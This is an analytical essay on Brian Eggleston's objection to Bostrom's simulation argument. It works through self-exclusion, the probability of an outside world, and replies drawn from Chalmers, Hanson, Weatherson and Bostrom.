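# Brian Eggleston's objection to Bostrom's simulation argument

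## Bostrom's argument and the review it drew

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument concerns how likely it is that people like us live in a computer simulation. Brian Eggleston objected in a short review that people in simulations our own civilization might run cannot count towards the chance that we live in a simulation, because we know we are not those people. He holds that if they are excluded, the argument depends on how likely we think it is that some world other than ours exists.

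Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, asks the reader to suppose that later generations have vastly more computing power than we do, and that they use a little of it to simulate their forebears in detail. They could run such simulations in great numbers. If the simulated people are conscious, most minds with experiences like ours might belong to them, and only a few to the original biological race. Anyone who expects our descendants to do this on a large scale then has to explain why we should be among the few. (*The Philosophical Quarterly* printed the paper under a slightly different title, *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*)

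### What the argument assumes

Simulated people can be conscious only if a mind can run on a computer as well as on a brain, provided the right computation takes place. Philosophers call this assumption substrate-independence. Bostrom admits that it is not entirely uncontroversial and takes it as given, but he needs only a weak form of it. He assumes that a computer running a suitable program would in fact be conscious, without claiming that this is a necessary truth about minds. The program would be suitable if it copied the computational processes of a human brain in fine detail, say at the level of individual synapses. He does not assume that behaving like a human in every situation would be enough. Neurotransmitters and other chemicals smaller than a synapse also matter to thought, and Bostrom can allow for that, so long as they affect experience only through their effect on the brain's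 computation.

The other assumption is about computing power. Bostrom calls a civilization posthuman when it has acquired most of the technology that known physical laws and limits on materials and energy allow. He sets no date for this, and his argument works equally well if it takes hundreds of thousands of years. He estimates such a civilization's computing power from designs that use only mechanisms we already understand. One published design, for a machine the size of a sugar cube, would perform 10²¹ instructions per second. A rough estimate for a computer with the mass of a large planet is 10⁴² operations per second.

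Bostrom compares this with the computing power needed to simulate a human brain. Extrapolating from the retina's contrast-enhancing circuitry, whose function engineers have already reproduced, gives about 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain. Counting synapses and how often they fire gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. He multiplies 100 billion humans by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and gets roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations for all of human mental history. The product is actually about ten times higher, at 10³⁴ to 10³⁷. He calls a simulation of that whole history an ancestor-simulation. On his figures, one planet-sized computer could run it with less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. With the arithmetic corrected, the upper estimate is about fifteen millionths. Bostrom remarks that an error of several orders of magnitude would make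 little difference, since a posthuman civilization might build an astronomical number of such computers.

The brains need a world around them, and simulating the universe down to the quantum level is infeasible without radically new physics. Bostrom argues that the simulators need only keep people from noticing anything odd. They could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in highly compressed form, and fill in what an electron microscope shows when someone looks through it. If somebody did spot an anomaly, they could edit that person's brain state, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. Most of the computing power would therefore still go to simulating the brains.

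Bostrom says this discussion of computing is not philosophically necessary, but it gives the reader a reason to take the rest seriously.

### The formula and the three alternatives

The core of the paper is a fraction: of all observers with human-type experiences, how many live in simulations? Bostrom calls it f_sim and builds it from these quantities:

- f_p is the fraction of all human-level technological civilizations that survive to reach a posthuman stage.
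- f_I is the share of posthuman civilizations that want to run ancestor-simulations. A civilization also counts if only some of its members want to, provided they can afford to run a significant number.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that these interested civilizations run.
- H is the average number of individuals who have lived in a civilization before it becomes posthuman.

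Averaged over all human-level civilizations, each one accounts for f_p · f_I · N_I ancestor-simulations, each with H people in it. Each also has H people of its own who lived before any posthuman stage, whether or not it ever got there. Dividing the simulated people by everyone, H cancels and leaves

f_sim = (f_p · f_I · N_I) / (f_p · f_I · N_I + 1)

Suppose, for illustration, that one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested in running ancestor-simulations, and each interested civilization runs a million of them. The product is 100, so f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. For f_sim to fall to one half, the product must fall to 1. At a million simulations each, that means only one civilization in a million runs them. A million is very small by the standard of the computing estimate, and the larger N_I is, the rarer simulating civilizations must be if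 simulated people are not to vastly outnumber everyone else.

The formula in Bostrom's original argument has a flaw. A later article reports it and offers two fixes, each of which preserves the conclusion. Bostrom lists the article on *The Simulation Argument*, the website where he collects the debate.

Since N_I is enormous, Bostrom infers that at least one of three things must be true:

1. f_p is close to zero: almost no civilization at our level reaches a posthuman stage.
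2. f_I is close to zero: almost no posthuman civilization is interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. f_sim is close to one: almost all people with our kind of experiences live in simulations.

If the first is true, humankind will almost certainly fail to become posthuman too, since we have no good reason to think our species is especially protected. A dangerous technology might wipe us out, or technological civilization might collapse and leave primitive societies on Earth indefinitely. The second requires a remarkable convergence among advanced civilizations. Nearly all of them would have to decide that running ancestor-simulations is wrong and enforce a ban on every wealthy individual who wanted to run one anyway. Alternatively, nearly all posthumans might lose the desire to run them.

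The argument concludes that at least one of the three alternatives holds, though readers often take the third alternative for the conclusion. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to spread one's credence, or degree of belief, roughly evenly among the three. When the philosopher Anthony Brueckner misread him on this point, Bostrom (2009) replied in *The Simulation Argument* that he does not argue that we should believe we are in a simulation, and that he believes we are probably not in one.

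If Bostrom's argument works, it rules out believing both that our descendants will probably run large numbers of ancestor-simulations and that we live in the original world. Bostrom adds that if we created ancestor-simulations ourselves, that would be strong evidence against the first two alternatives, and we would have to conclude that we live in a simulation. Eggleston's objection bears directly on this inference, because he denies that the people we would create could count towards the chance that we are simulated ourselves.

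### From a fraction to a degree of belief

The formula concerns how many people live in simulations. To get from there to what *you* should believe about yourself, Bostrom needs a further premise, which he calls a bland indifference principle. Suppose you knew what fraction of all people with experiences like ours are simulated, and call it x. If you had no information suggesting that your own experiences are more or less likely than other people's to be simulated ones, then your credence that you live in a simulation should equal x. In symbols,

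Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

where Cr stands for credence and SIM for the hypothesis that you are in a simulation.

The principle is easiest to apply when all the minds are exactly alike, with the same experiences and information. Bostrom maintains that it also holds when the minds merely resemble one another as human minds do, and he gives an example from genetics. Suppose that x% of the population carries a certain sequence, S, in what is commonly called junk DNA. S has no effects that anyone could notice without a gene assay, and no known correlation with any observable trait. Then, unless you have had your DNA sequenced, you should be x% confident that you carry S. Carriers and non-carriers have different minds and lives, but this doesn't matter, because everybody's mind is different and none of the differences is evidence about who carries S. Bostrom claims that the same reasoning applies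 when S is the property of living in a simulation.

Bostrom also supports the principle with an argument about betting. If almost everyone lives in a simulation and everyone follows the principle by betting that they do, almost everyone wins, whereas almost everyone would lose by betting the other way.

The principle is bland because it covers only the question of which observer you are, and only when you have no information about the answer. It does not imply that any two hypotheses are equally probable whenever we know of no reason to prefer one. A general rule like that leads to Bertrand's paradox, in which the same state of ignorance yields different probabilities depending on how one divides the possibilities. The restriction also separates Bostrom's argument from the doomsday argument, which concerns how soon humanity will die out. The doomsday argument requires you to reason as if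 you were a random member of all the humans who will ever live, even though you know you live in the early twenty-first century. Bostrom's principle does not apply when you know which group you belong to, just as the x% figure no longer applies to someone who has seen their own sequencing results.

That condition is the opening for Eggleston, who thinks that we do know something relevant about one group of simulated people.

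### The review

Eggleston's review is on the website of a Stanford course, Symbolic Systems 205. Symbolic Systems is the university's interdisciplinary programme on minds, computers and language, and courses numbered 201 to 209 met its requirement for an advanced small seminar, according to the Stanford Bulletin's *Symbolic Systems* (2008). The review may well be a student's paper. In *Symbolic Systems 202*, his guidelines for a neighbouring course, Todd Davies (2004) told students that their final papers would be posted on the course site unless they objected. But that was a different course, and nothing in the review identifies its author as a student.

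It is also undated. It cites the 2003 *Philosophical Quarterly* paper at the end (with the volume number given as 57 instead of 53), so Eggleston finished it after he knew of that publication. Bostrom lectured on the simulation argument in Stanford's symbolic systems series on 19 May 2006, according to a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), which he directed at Oxford. There is no evidence that the lecture and the review are connected.

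Bostrom's website does not list the review among the commentaries in either the copy archived in December 2008 or the July 2026 copy. In 2008 he included a master's thesis alongside the journal articles in *The Simulation Argument*, so he was not excluding student work. We can't tell from the omission whether he ever read Eggleston.

Eggleston does not contest substrate-independence, which he describes as the claim that a sufficiently detailed model of a mind would think as we do. He calls the computing assumption "a grand one" but expressly grants it. His objection is therefore directed at someone who already accepts that simulated people would be conscious and that future computers could hold any number of them.

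Eggleston's summary of Bostrom is looser than the original. He opens by saying Bostrom thinks we probably live in a simulation, which Bostrom denies, though the review ends by stating the three alternatives correctly. He also states the principle of indifference in the broad form that Bostrom was careful to avoid. He combines the first two alternatives, noting that for his purposes it doesn't matter whether civilizations never gain the ability to run simulations or gain it and never use it. He treats the resulting two options as equally likely, so he advises us to live as if we were half sure that our world is simulated. Bostrom divides his belief evenly among three alternatives, which would make the probability about a third.

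Much of the review is about how believing we live in a simulation should affect what we do. Eggleston suggests that if we don't want the simulators to switch us off, we should keep them interested, perhaps by making dramatic events more likely, and try to work out what behaviour they reward. Bostrom is much calmer, and thinks that even if we live in a simulation, ordinary empirical study of the world we see is our best guide to it, and we can go on making plans for tomorrow. These practical questions don't affect Eggleston's objection, which is only to the probability calculation.

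There the notation needs some care. Eggleston writes the expected number of simulated people as

[1 − P(DOOM)] · N · H

where P(DOOM) is the probability that humanity goes extinct before the posthuman stage, N the average number of simulations that a civilization able to run them would run, and H the average number of people in each. The published paper has no P(DOOM) in its formula; f_p stands in that place. The notation goes back to the draft that Bostrom circulated two years earlier. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, introduces DOOM as a symbol for humanity's extinction before the posthuman stage, and sets out to calculate an "expected fraction" of simulated observers where the published version has an "actual fraction". The three propositions that close Eggleston's review also match the draft's conclusion almost word for word. He seems to have worked from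 the draft while citing the published paper, which would also explain why he gives 2001 as the year of original publication.

P(DOOM) is about our own civilization, while f_p is about all civilizations at our level. In the draft, Bostrom treated the two as interchangeable, reasoning that our estimates of them should agree unless we have evidence that our civilization is special. By 2003 he had separated them, using the general fraction in the formula and then inferring our own species' prospects from it. Eggleston objects to the older version, in which the fate of our own civilization enters the calculation from the start.

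## Eggleston's objection: simulations we run cannot contain us

Eggleston thinks the older formula is wrong to count the inhabitants of simulations that we run. If we run a simulation, we know we are not inside it, because we made it. Its inhabitants may be conscious and may outnumber us a million to one, but they don't add to the chance that we are simulated. Cannon (2025), in *Bayesian Generalized Simulation Argument and Calculator*, calls the rule that leaves them out self-exclusion.

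### Which simulated people we could be

People cannot live in a simulation that their own civilization runs, because the civilization has to exist before it can run the simulation. Suppose an original civilization, Alpha, simulates another, Beta, and Beta's people later build computers inside their simulated world and simulate a third, Gamma. Beta's people can be sure that they don't live in Gamma, since Gamma exists only because of them. But they would be wrong to infer that nobody simulates them, because Alpha does. The rule applies to simulated and original people alike, and it rules out only the simulations that their own civilization makes.

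Bostrom's bland indifference principle applies only while we have no information about which of the people in question we are, but Beta's people know they are not in Gamma. Eggleston extends the point to simulations that don't exist yet. He excludes every simulated person we will ever create and holds that indifference is justified only among the people who remain.

The philosopher David Chalmers considers the same step in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, which accompany his 2022 book on virtual worlds. Suppose you have just created a trillion simulated people. All of them have the property of being created by you, and you lack it, so you can't be any of them. But Chalmers also has an example that shows how much this leaves open. You press a red button and thereby create a trillion people, each of whom has the experience of pressing a green one. Your experience of red tells you that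 you are not one of them. For all you know, though, somebody else pressed a green button and created a trillion people who experience pressing a red one, and you are one of those. (Philosophers disagree about the case in which the people you create have exactly your experiences, including that of creating a trillion people.)

For Eggleston everything then depends on whether there is a somebody else.

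### The outside world enters the formula

The draft formula for the expected number of simulated people was

[1 − P(DOOM)] · N · H

Eggleston points out a hidden factor in the chance that simulations become possible somewhere. A civilization can gain the power to run simulations only if there is first a civilization with the potential to gain it. Let W be the proposition that a world containing such a civilization exists. The chance that simulations become possible somewhere is then P(W) · [1 − P(DOOM)]. As long as our own world counts, W is certainly true because we exist, so P(W) = 1 and the factor doesn't change the product.

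Once we exclude the simulations we might run ourselves, our own world can no longer make W true. W now has to mean that a world *other than ours* contains a civilization that could come to run ancestor-simulations, and the expected number of simulated people we might be is

P(W) · [1 − P(DOOM | W)] · N · H

Nobody has observed such a world, so P(W) could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Eggleston concludes that if P(W) is very small, we can't infer that we are probably simulated.

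In Bostrom's draft, DOOM stood for the extinction of humanity, but in the new formula it has to stand for the extinction of the outside civilization before it can simulate anyone. The formula no longer depends on our own future. Someone could therefore believe that humanity will survive, that posthuman civilizations like to run ancestor-simulations, that our descendants will run billions of them, and that we nevertheless live in the original world. Bostrom argues that this combination is untenable, but Eggleston says that anyone who thinks we are probably alone can hold it.

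Chalmers accepts that the exclusion raises this possibility, but he doesn't think it weakens the argument much. He restricts the argument to people whom we have not created, directly or indirectly, and holds that simulated people would still be the majority among them unless something prevents it, such as our being the only original humanlike population in the universe. Cannon's version of Eggleston's argument adds this to Bostrom's three alternatives as a fourth, stated as near-certainty that our world is the first or only one to produce humans. Cannon counts only civilizations that came before ours, a condition that Eggleston's review does not contain.

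Eggleston's last sentence states his conclusion backwards. He writes that, depending on P(W), it is possible "to deny the conjunction of the denials" of the three alternatives. That conjunction is the claim that all three alternatives are false, so denying it means accepting that at least one is true, which is what Bostrom claims. Eggleston must have meant that we can *accept* the conjunction, as the rest of the review makes clear. The phrase comes from the end of Bostrom's draft, where Bostrom calls the conjunction untenable, and Eggleston seems to have added one negation too many.

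Other parts of the formula are less rigorous than this. Eggleston defines W as the existence of a world with a suitable civilization, but later describes P(W) as the probability that any other world exists. The second probability is at least as high as the first, since another world might be empty. He also uses the probability that *at least one* civilization gains the power to simulate as the expected number of civilizations that do. The two are equal if there can be only one outside civilization. If there are a thousand, each with an even chance of surviving to gain that power, the expected number is 500, but the formula counts at most one.

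It is also unclear how far away the outside world has to be. Eggleston's wording excludes everyone "from our universe", but his reason, that we know we didn't create ourselves, gives no ground for excluding simulations run by strangers in a distant galaxy. The answer affects how small P(W) can be. Bostrom (2002) reports in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* that the cosmological theories most favoured at the time imply an infinite world, with infinitely many planets, stars and galaxies. If a civilization like ours has any real chance of arising on a suitable planet, others almost certainly exist in such a world. If we live in a simulation, our telescopes may reveal nothing about the real cosmos, but an outside world still exists because somebody is running the simulation.

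### How small is small enough?

Eggleston says that P(W) might be "very small" and gives no figure. He also stops at the expected number of simulated people and never works out the new fraction. In the draft, Bostrom divided the expected number of simulated people by that number plus H, the people of one unsimulated civilization. Doing the same with Eggleston's expression, and cancelling H, gives

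P(W) · [1 − P(DOOM | W)] · N / (P(W) · [1 − P(DOOM | W)] · N + 1)

The following example uses numbers invented for this report. Suppose there is at most one outside civilization, with an even chance of surviving to the posthuman stage, so that P(DOOM | W) = 0.5. If it survives, it runs a million ancestor-simulations. The middle column below uses the formula just given. The right-hand column averages the fraction of people who are simulated across the possible cases, weighting each case by its probability.

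| P(W) | Expected simulated people divided by expected people | Average of the possible fractions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999998 | about 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.9998 | about 0.005 |
| 0.000001 | 1/3 | about 0.0000005 |

By the first method, Eggleston's objection has almost no effect unless P(W) is extremely low. Someone who gives the outside world only a one in a hundred chance should still be 99.98% sure of being simulated. P(W) has to fall to two in a million to bring the result down to one half. These figures assume a million simulations, which is a modest number. By Bostrom's estimate of computing power, with his arithmetic corrected, a single planet-sized computer could run about two trillion ancestor-simulations in a year, even using his highest estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain. With that many simulations, P(W) would have to be about one in a trillion to bring the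 result down to one half.

By the second method, a P(W) of one in a hundred is low enough to make it unlikely that we are simulated. There is a 0.5% chance that the outside civilization exists and survives, in which case nearly everyone is simulated. Otherwise (99.5%), nobody we might be is simulated. The average fraction simulated is therefore about 0.005.

The gap arises because the first method gives extra weight to hypotheses with more people in them. In the example, the hypothesis that outside simulators exist starts with a probability of 0.005, but if it is true, there are 1,000,001 civilizations' worth of people. The rival hypothesis starts at 0.995 and has one civilization's worth. Adding up people before dividing amounts to multiplying each probability by the corresponding population, which gives about 5,000 against about 1. The odds of outside simulators existing therefore shift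 from about 200 to 1 against to about 5,000 to 1 in favour, without any new observations.

Some philosophers defend such a rule, known as the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. This is a substantial and disputed claim, and it is not part of Bostrom's bland principle, which covers what your credence should be if you know the fraction of people who are simulated. If you don't know the fraction, you have to weigh each possible value by how probable you think it is, which is the averaging method. Chalmers states explicitly that one's credence in being simulated should equal the expected fraction of people who are. There are also other ways to reach the high figure. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, deliberately uses expected numbers, with the probabilities one would hold on the assumption that one is *not* simulated.

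Given self-exclusion, if we live in a simulation, then an outside world exists (W), because somebody other than us must be running the simulation. A proposition can't be more probable than something it entails, so our credence that we are simulated can't exceed our credence in W on the same evidence. We therefore can't combine a credence of 0.9998 in being simulated with a credence of 0.01 in W. Anyone who uses the first method has to say that 0.01 was only the starting point, and that the bare fact of existing has raised the probability of W to at least 0.9998. Anyone unwilling to say that should use the second method, and then Eggleston is right that a modestly small P(W) blocks the conclusion.

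The check also works against Eggleston, because any good reason for thinking that we are probably simulated is also a good reason for thinking that an outside world exists. He treats P(W) as something we can settle on general grounds before doing the calculation. But anyone still undecided about whether they are simulated is also undecided about how probable W is, and starting with a tiny P(W) means starting out nearly certain that one is not simulated.

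Averaging also causes trouble for Bostrom's draft, even without self-exclusion. In the top row of the table, P(W) is 1, as in the original argument, and the average is about one half. If someone is half sure that the only civilization will die out, and sure that it will run simulations if it doesn't, they should be half sure that they are simulated. None of the draft's three alternatives then holds, since neither extinction nor living in a simulation is close to certain. Chalmers makes the general point that we can be confident that one of Bostrom's alternatives is true without being confident of any particular one. The formal argument in the published paper avoids this problem because its alternatives concern the actual fractions, not how sure anyone is of them. Eggleston adopted the draft's method of adding up expected people, so he used the version of the argument on which his objection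 is weakest.

### Living as if half sure

Before raising his objection, Eggleston gives the practical advice to live as if we were "half sure" that our world is simulated. He derives this advice from utility theory, under which we judge each action by its value in a simulated world and in an original one, weighted by the probability of each.

Eggleston's weighting is sound, but his figure of one half depends on merging two of Bostrom's three alternatives. An even split among all three gives a third, and dividing the first into extinction and permanent stagnation, both of which Bostrom discusses, gives a quarter. These answers differ only in how the alternatives are divided. Bostrom's principle supports none of them, including his own third, because it doesn't cover hypotheses about what civilizations do. He offered the even split only as a sensible response to ignorance. In *The Simulation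 Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) now gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number, partly because a number would suggest false precision.

Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, reaches a probability close to Eggleston's one half by a more technical method. Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, also merges the first two alternatives into the hypothesis that nobody ever simulates conscious beings, whether from inability or from choice. Kipping gives this hypothesis and its rival a prior probability of one half each, then averages over the two. Even if simulators exist, one world is the original, so the chance of being simulated comes out slightly under one half. With a million simulations it is 0.4999995. This result comes almost entirely from the equal priors, and adding simulations never raises it above one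 half. Kipping regards one half as the most generous figure, and notes that one could give the simulation hypothesis a lower prior because it is much more complex.

Eggleston can't keep the probability of one half once he has made his objection, even if it was reasonable before, yet he never revises his advice. If simulations we run ourselves don't count, then an even chance that simulations happen at all is not an even chance that we are in one. In the averaging example, with P(W) at 0.01, we should live as if we were half a percent sure that we are in a simulation. This can change what it makes sense to do. Suppose a stunt would lower our well-being by 1 unit in an original world but raise it by 10 in a simulated one, by pleasing whoever is watching. The stunt has an expected gain of 4.5 at even odds, but an expected loss of about 0.95 at half a percent.

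The economist Robin Hanson had already recommended, as Eggleston does, keeping the simulators entertained and behaving in ways they might reward. *How To Live In A Simulation* (Hanson, 2001) responded to Bostrom's draft within months, and Bostrom's revised draft cites Hanson. Eggleston's review doesn't mention Hanson.

Hanson also reasons by weighted averages, but he gives a basis for his picture of the simulators. He guesses at future simulations from the ones people make now, so he expects most to be for entertainment. His central example is a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, run for one future guest. If the guest wanders off into the city, the computer may erase the other partygoers and create people in the street. A simulated partygoer who wants to go on living should discourage anyone from leaving, make sure everybody has a good time, and worry less about saving for retirement,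 since the simulation will end before then. Hanson generalizes from cases like this, advising people to live more for today, care less about distant people who may be mere background, be entertaining and praiseworthy, and keep famous people happy in case one of them is a visitor from the future.

Most of this advice depends on the simulation being short or partial. Hanson says that if every simulation faithfully reproduced the whole of human history, the only lessons would be for people who want to influence "real" history or impress "real" people. Bostrom's argument concerns ancestor-simulations, which cover a civilization's whole mental history. In *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* he also considers simulations of a single person's life, and says there would have to be vastly more of these than ancestor-simulations for most simulated people to live in them. By his figures, an ancestor-simulation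 contains 100 billion people, so there would have to be about 100 billion single-person simulations for each ancestor-simulation. The review combines Bostrom's probability, which is about complete histories, with advice suited to a short or partial simulation such as Hanson's party.

Bostrom does take seriously the possibility that simulators might end our world. A simulated civilization that became posthuman would need enormous computing power, so the simulators might stop the simulation just before that point. Behaving dramatically would not reduce the computing power needed. Bostrom also anticipated Eggleston's thought about rewards. In the published paper, he observes that if nobody can be sure of living in the original world, everybody has to consider that simulators may judge their conduct, perhaps by moral standards, and that even the original civilization would then have a reason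 to behave well. Yet he thought the implications "not all that radical", because we know so little about what posthumans want.

Bostrom has kept to that view. In 2025 he wrote that Hanson's considerations may be sound as far as they go but are "quite weak", and that other considerations partly cancel or outweigh them. He thinks they may matter for how we create superintelligent machines. For everyday life he recommends doing roughly what we should do anyway: brushing our teeth, getting enough sleep, and being kind to people and animals.

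## Bostrom's answers

Bostrom has apparently never replied to Eggleston, and the 2025 FAQ on his website does not name him. But some of his answers to other people are relevant to whether we can ignore the simulations we might run ourselves.

Bostrom's closest answer to Eggleston's objection is his reply to the suggestion that we might be in a very early generation, with all the simulated people still to come. Bostrom agrees that we might be, and says the question is how probable this is. Suppose that, across all time, far more people with experiences like ours live inside simulations than outside them. None of these people can tell which generation they belong to, so if they all guess that they are in a very early one, almost all of them are wrong, as in Bostrom's argument about betting. Bostrom and the podcaster Joe Rogan spent much of their September 2019 conversation on the same suggestion.

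Eggleston's point differs slightly from the early-generation suggestion, which is about timing. He excludes the people we create because we create them, and would still exclude them once the simulations were running. But Bostrom's reply to the early-generation suggestion also works against Eggleston, as a small example shows.

### Four civilizations

Suppose that an original civilization runs three simulations, each an exact copy of its own history, and that there are no other civilizations. When each of the four civilizations reaches its own year 2026, nobody in it has run an ancestor-simulation yet, and people in all four have the same experiences. Somebody in each civilization says, "We are not in any simulation that we will run."

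All four remarks are true, even though three of the four speakers live in simulations, because "we" refers to a different civilization each time. In the original, the remark rules out all three copies. In a copy, as in Beta earlier, it rules out only the simulations that the copy will run, and none of the four civilizations is one of those.

A speaker can't learn where they are from a remark that is true wherever anyone makes it. If we initially give each of the four civilizations a one-quarter probability of being ours, the remark shouldn't change those probabilities, which leaves a 75% chance that we live in a copy. Similarly, four people in a row of numbered rooms all know that they are not in the room next door, but none of them can work out their room number from that. Eggleston's exclusion would help us only if we knew that the three copies were *our* simulations, and we could know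 that only if we already knew that we were in the original.

Eggleston can reasonably reply that the example assumes we might be in one of the copies. If we are, there is an original civilization outside our world, and P(W) is the probability that such a civilization exists. Someone certain that nothing exists outside our world can accept that three of the four civilizations are simulated and still insist that ours is the one that isn't simulated.

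That certainty would need support, though. W requires a world *other than ours*, so its truth also depends on who is speaking. In the example, W is true for people in the copies and false for people in the original. Once we know that these four civilizations exist, P(W) is therefore the probability that we are in a copy. A general reluctance to believe in unseen worlds can't make P(W) small, because the same four civilizations exist whichever one is ours.

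But we don't know that there are four civilizations. We have seen one, and we have a forecast of what its descendants will do. If we are the original, the forecast is about the three copies, but if we are in a copy, it is about further simulations that our copy might run, and we also have to infer that the original exists. Bostrom's reply starts after this inference, with a world in which simulated people are already the great majority. In AI Podcast Clips' *Nick Bostrom on the Joe Rogan Podcast Conversation About the Simulation*, an interviewer asks why we would be in a simulation now just because somebody eventually creates one, and Bostrom again begins by supposing that the third alternative is true.

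### What creating simulations would tell us

People in the four civilizations can't tell in 2026 which one they live in, but this may change later. If the simulators stop the three copies before the copies can run simulations of their own, only the original ever creates any. People who know that their civilization has created simulations can then be sure that they are not simulated.

Bostrom infers the opposite in the 2003 paper, where he says that creating ancestor-simulations would oblige us to conclude that we live in one. Yet he also takes this possibility seriously. He thinks that most civilizations may be simulated ones that never run simulations themselves, because simulators may step in to save computing power, unless the original world allows infinite computation.

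His inference can still hold if some of the copies run simulations of their own. Suppose that each of the three copies also runs three simulations, and that the simulating stops there. Of the resulting 13 civilizations, four create simulations, and three of those four are simulated. Somebody who learned only that their civilization had created simulations should then be 75% confident of being simulated. But creating simulations hardly helps us decide whether we live in the world with 13 civilizations or the one with four, because the share of civilizations that create them is nearly the same in both (four thirteenths and a quarter). We would have to judge on other grounds how far the simulating goes.

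According to Chalmers in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Bostrom has also taken a position on a more extreme case, in which I create a trillion perfect simulations of myself, each of whom also has the experience of creating a trillion simulations. Bostrom thinks I should then be much more confident that I am one of the simulated people than that I am their creator. This is the nearest he comes to contradicting Eggleston directly, since everyone in this case seems to remember creating the simulations, and almost all of them are mistaken.

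The philosopher Adam Elga reasons in the same way about a villain, Dr Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth by pressing a button. The Earth's defenders make ten exact duplicates of him and tell him that they will torture any duplicate who presses the button. Elga holds that Dr Evil should think it ten times as likely that he is a duplicate as that he is the original, and so should not press it. Many philosophers disagree and think the original still has reason to believe he is the original. Chalmers points out that even if Elga and Bostrom are right, the reasoning doesn't obviously apply when the simulated people have different experiences from their creator. For example, nobody in an ancestor-simulation of medieval Europe would seem to remember running such a simulation.

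Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, fix an error in Bostrom's formula about average populations, but the fix does not deal with self-exclusion. The formula uses the same average, H, for civilizations that run simulations and for those that don't. If the civilizations that run simulations had far fewer people before they did so, most people could live outside simulations even though simulated histories greatly outnumbered original ones. One fix is to assume that the two averages don't differ by an astronomical factor, and they show that the argument works if the difference is at most a factor of a million. The other is to count only people at a particular point in history, for instance the person in each civilization whose birth was the billionth closest to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor.

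Eggleston could use one condition in the second fix, that we must have no other information showing that we are not in a simulation. If simulators always stopped their copies before the copies could create simulations, then having created simulations would show that we are not in one. But we would only learn this about ourselves later, so it wouldn't entitle us to leave out our future simulations today.

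### If our evidence comes from inside a simulation

We expect future computers to be powerful because of what we know about physics. But if we live in a simulation, our physics may describe only the simulated world, and computers outside it could be quite different. Bostrom credits Fabien Besnard with an early version of this objection in 2004.

Bostrom answers the objection by considering two cases. If we are in a simulation, then the reality underneath ours evidently permits simulations and contains at least one, and the third alternative is true. If we are not in a simulation, we can take our evidence about computing at face value. That evidence suggests that advanced civilizations could run vast numbers of simulations, and the original argument then gives a high probability that at least one of the three alternatives holds. We should therefore accept the conclusion in either case. Bostrom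 had given this answer by September 2011, when he referred the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel to it in an email.

Whether this also meets Eggleston's objection depends on how one states the third alternative. Eggleston thinks we may well be in Bostrom's second case, living in the original world with descendants who will run billions of simulations. In the 2003 paper, the third alternative is that almost all people with our kind of experiences live in simulations. Eggleston can accept this, since it is true in his scenario, and add that we happen to be among the few who don't. In the FAQ, the third alternative is that *we* are almost certainly living in a simulation. To infer this from the existence of our descendants' simulations, Bostrom has to treat us as equally likely to be any of the people in them, which Eggleston rejects.

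The 2003 wording also causes a problem in the first case, because even if somebody has simulated us, ours might be the only simulation, so it doesn't follow that almost everyone like us is simulated. The answer therefore deals with Besnard's doubt about our evidence, but it assumes the use of indifference that Eggleston disputes.

Chalmers separates two easily confused arguments. One begins with the simulations that we will create. He thinks it may be illegitimate to infer from these that we are simulated, unless everyone with experiences like ours is equally likely to be us. The other begins with what humanlike civilizations do in general, and avoids that inference. Bostrom's formula suggests the general argument. But he ends the 2003 paper by saying that our descendants will almost certainly never run an ancestor-simulation unless we are living in one. This suggests the argument about us.

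### Weatherson's attack on indifference

The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, goes further than Eggleston, who accepts Bostrom's indifference principle for everyone except the people we create. Weatherson doubts that any acceptable version of the principle supports Bostrom's conclusion. He is willing to grant that simulated people will greatly outnumber unsimulated people, but denies that we must therefore think we are probably simulated.

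Weatherson considers a possible general rule behind the principle: for any property, your credence that you have it should equal the fraction of humanlike beings who have it. This is plainly wrong for properties you know about, since you may be sure that you like spaghetti westerns even if few people do. Weatherson argues that the rule also fails for properties you are unsure about. He imagines a woman who stubbed her toe while drinking vodka, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument, and who is confident that nobody else has had that exact experience. He then defines a "suman" as either a human who has had it or a simulated person who hasn't.

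Since almost nobody has had the toe-stubbing experience, nearly all simulated people are sumans. If more than 90% of humanlike beings are simulated, then under the rule the woman should be over 90% confident that she is simulated and over 85% confident that she is a suman. She must then be at least 75% confident that she is both. But a simulated suman has never had the experience, and she knows that she has. The rule must therefore treat "simulated" differently from "suman", and Weatherson argues that no purely formal restriction will do this.

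On the most favourable reading Weatherson considers, the rule applies only to credences held before any evidence comes in. Bostrom must then also assume that none of our evidence bears on whether we are simulated. Weatherson thinks we have no good reason to believe this. We may have no reason to think that stubbing a toe is more likely for humans than for simulated people, but that doesn't give us a reason to think it is *equally* likely for both. He adds that evidence may include more than experience. On some theories, a person who sees a real dagger has different evidence from a simulated person with the same visual experience, even if neither can tell the difference.

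The suman problem does not arise in the example of the four civilizations. The copies are exact, so the woman has three simulated counterparts who have also stubbed their toes. Among these four people, being a suman is the same as being human, so the rule gives both a probability of one quarter. The probability of being simulated is three quarters, and there is no contradiction. Weatherson's point about evidence still applies, because someone could hold that the original woman's evidence differs from her counterparts' evidence.

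Bostrom replied in 2005, in *The Simulation Argument: Reply to Weatherson*. He argues that Weatherson misinterpreted the principle, offered no sound argument against the correct interpretation, and did not address the original paper's reasons for it. One of those reasons is continuity. If everyone with our kind of experiences were simulated, we could deduce that we were. Bostrom therefore finds it plausible that our confidence should rise smoothly towards certainty as the simulated fraction rises through 98%, 99% and 99.9999%.

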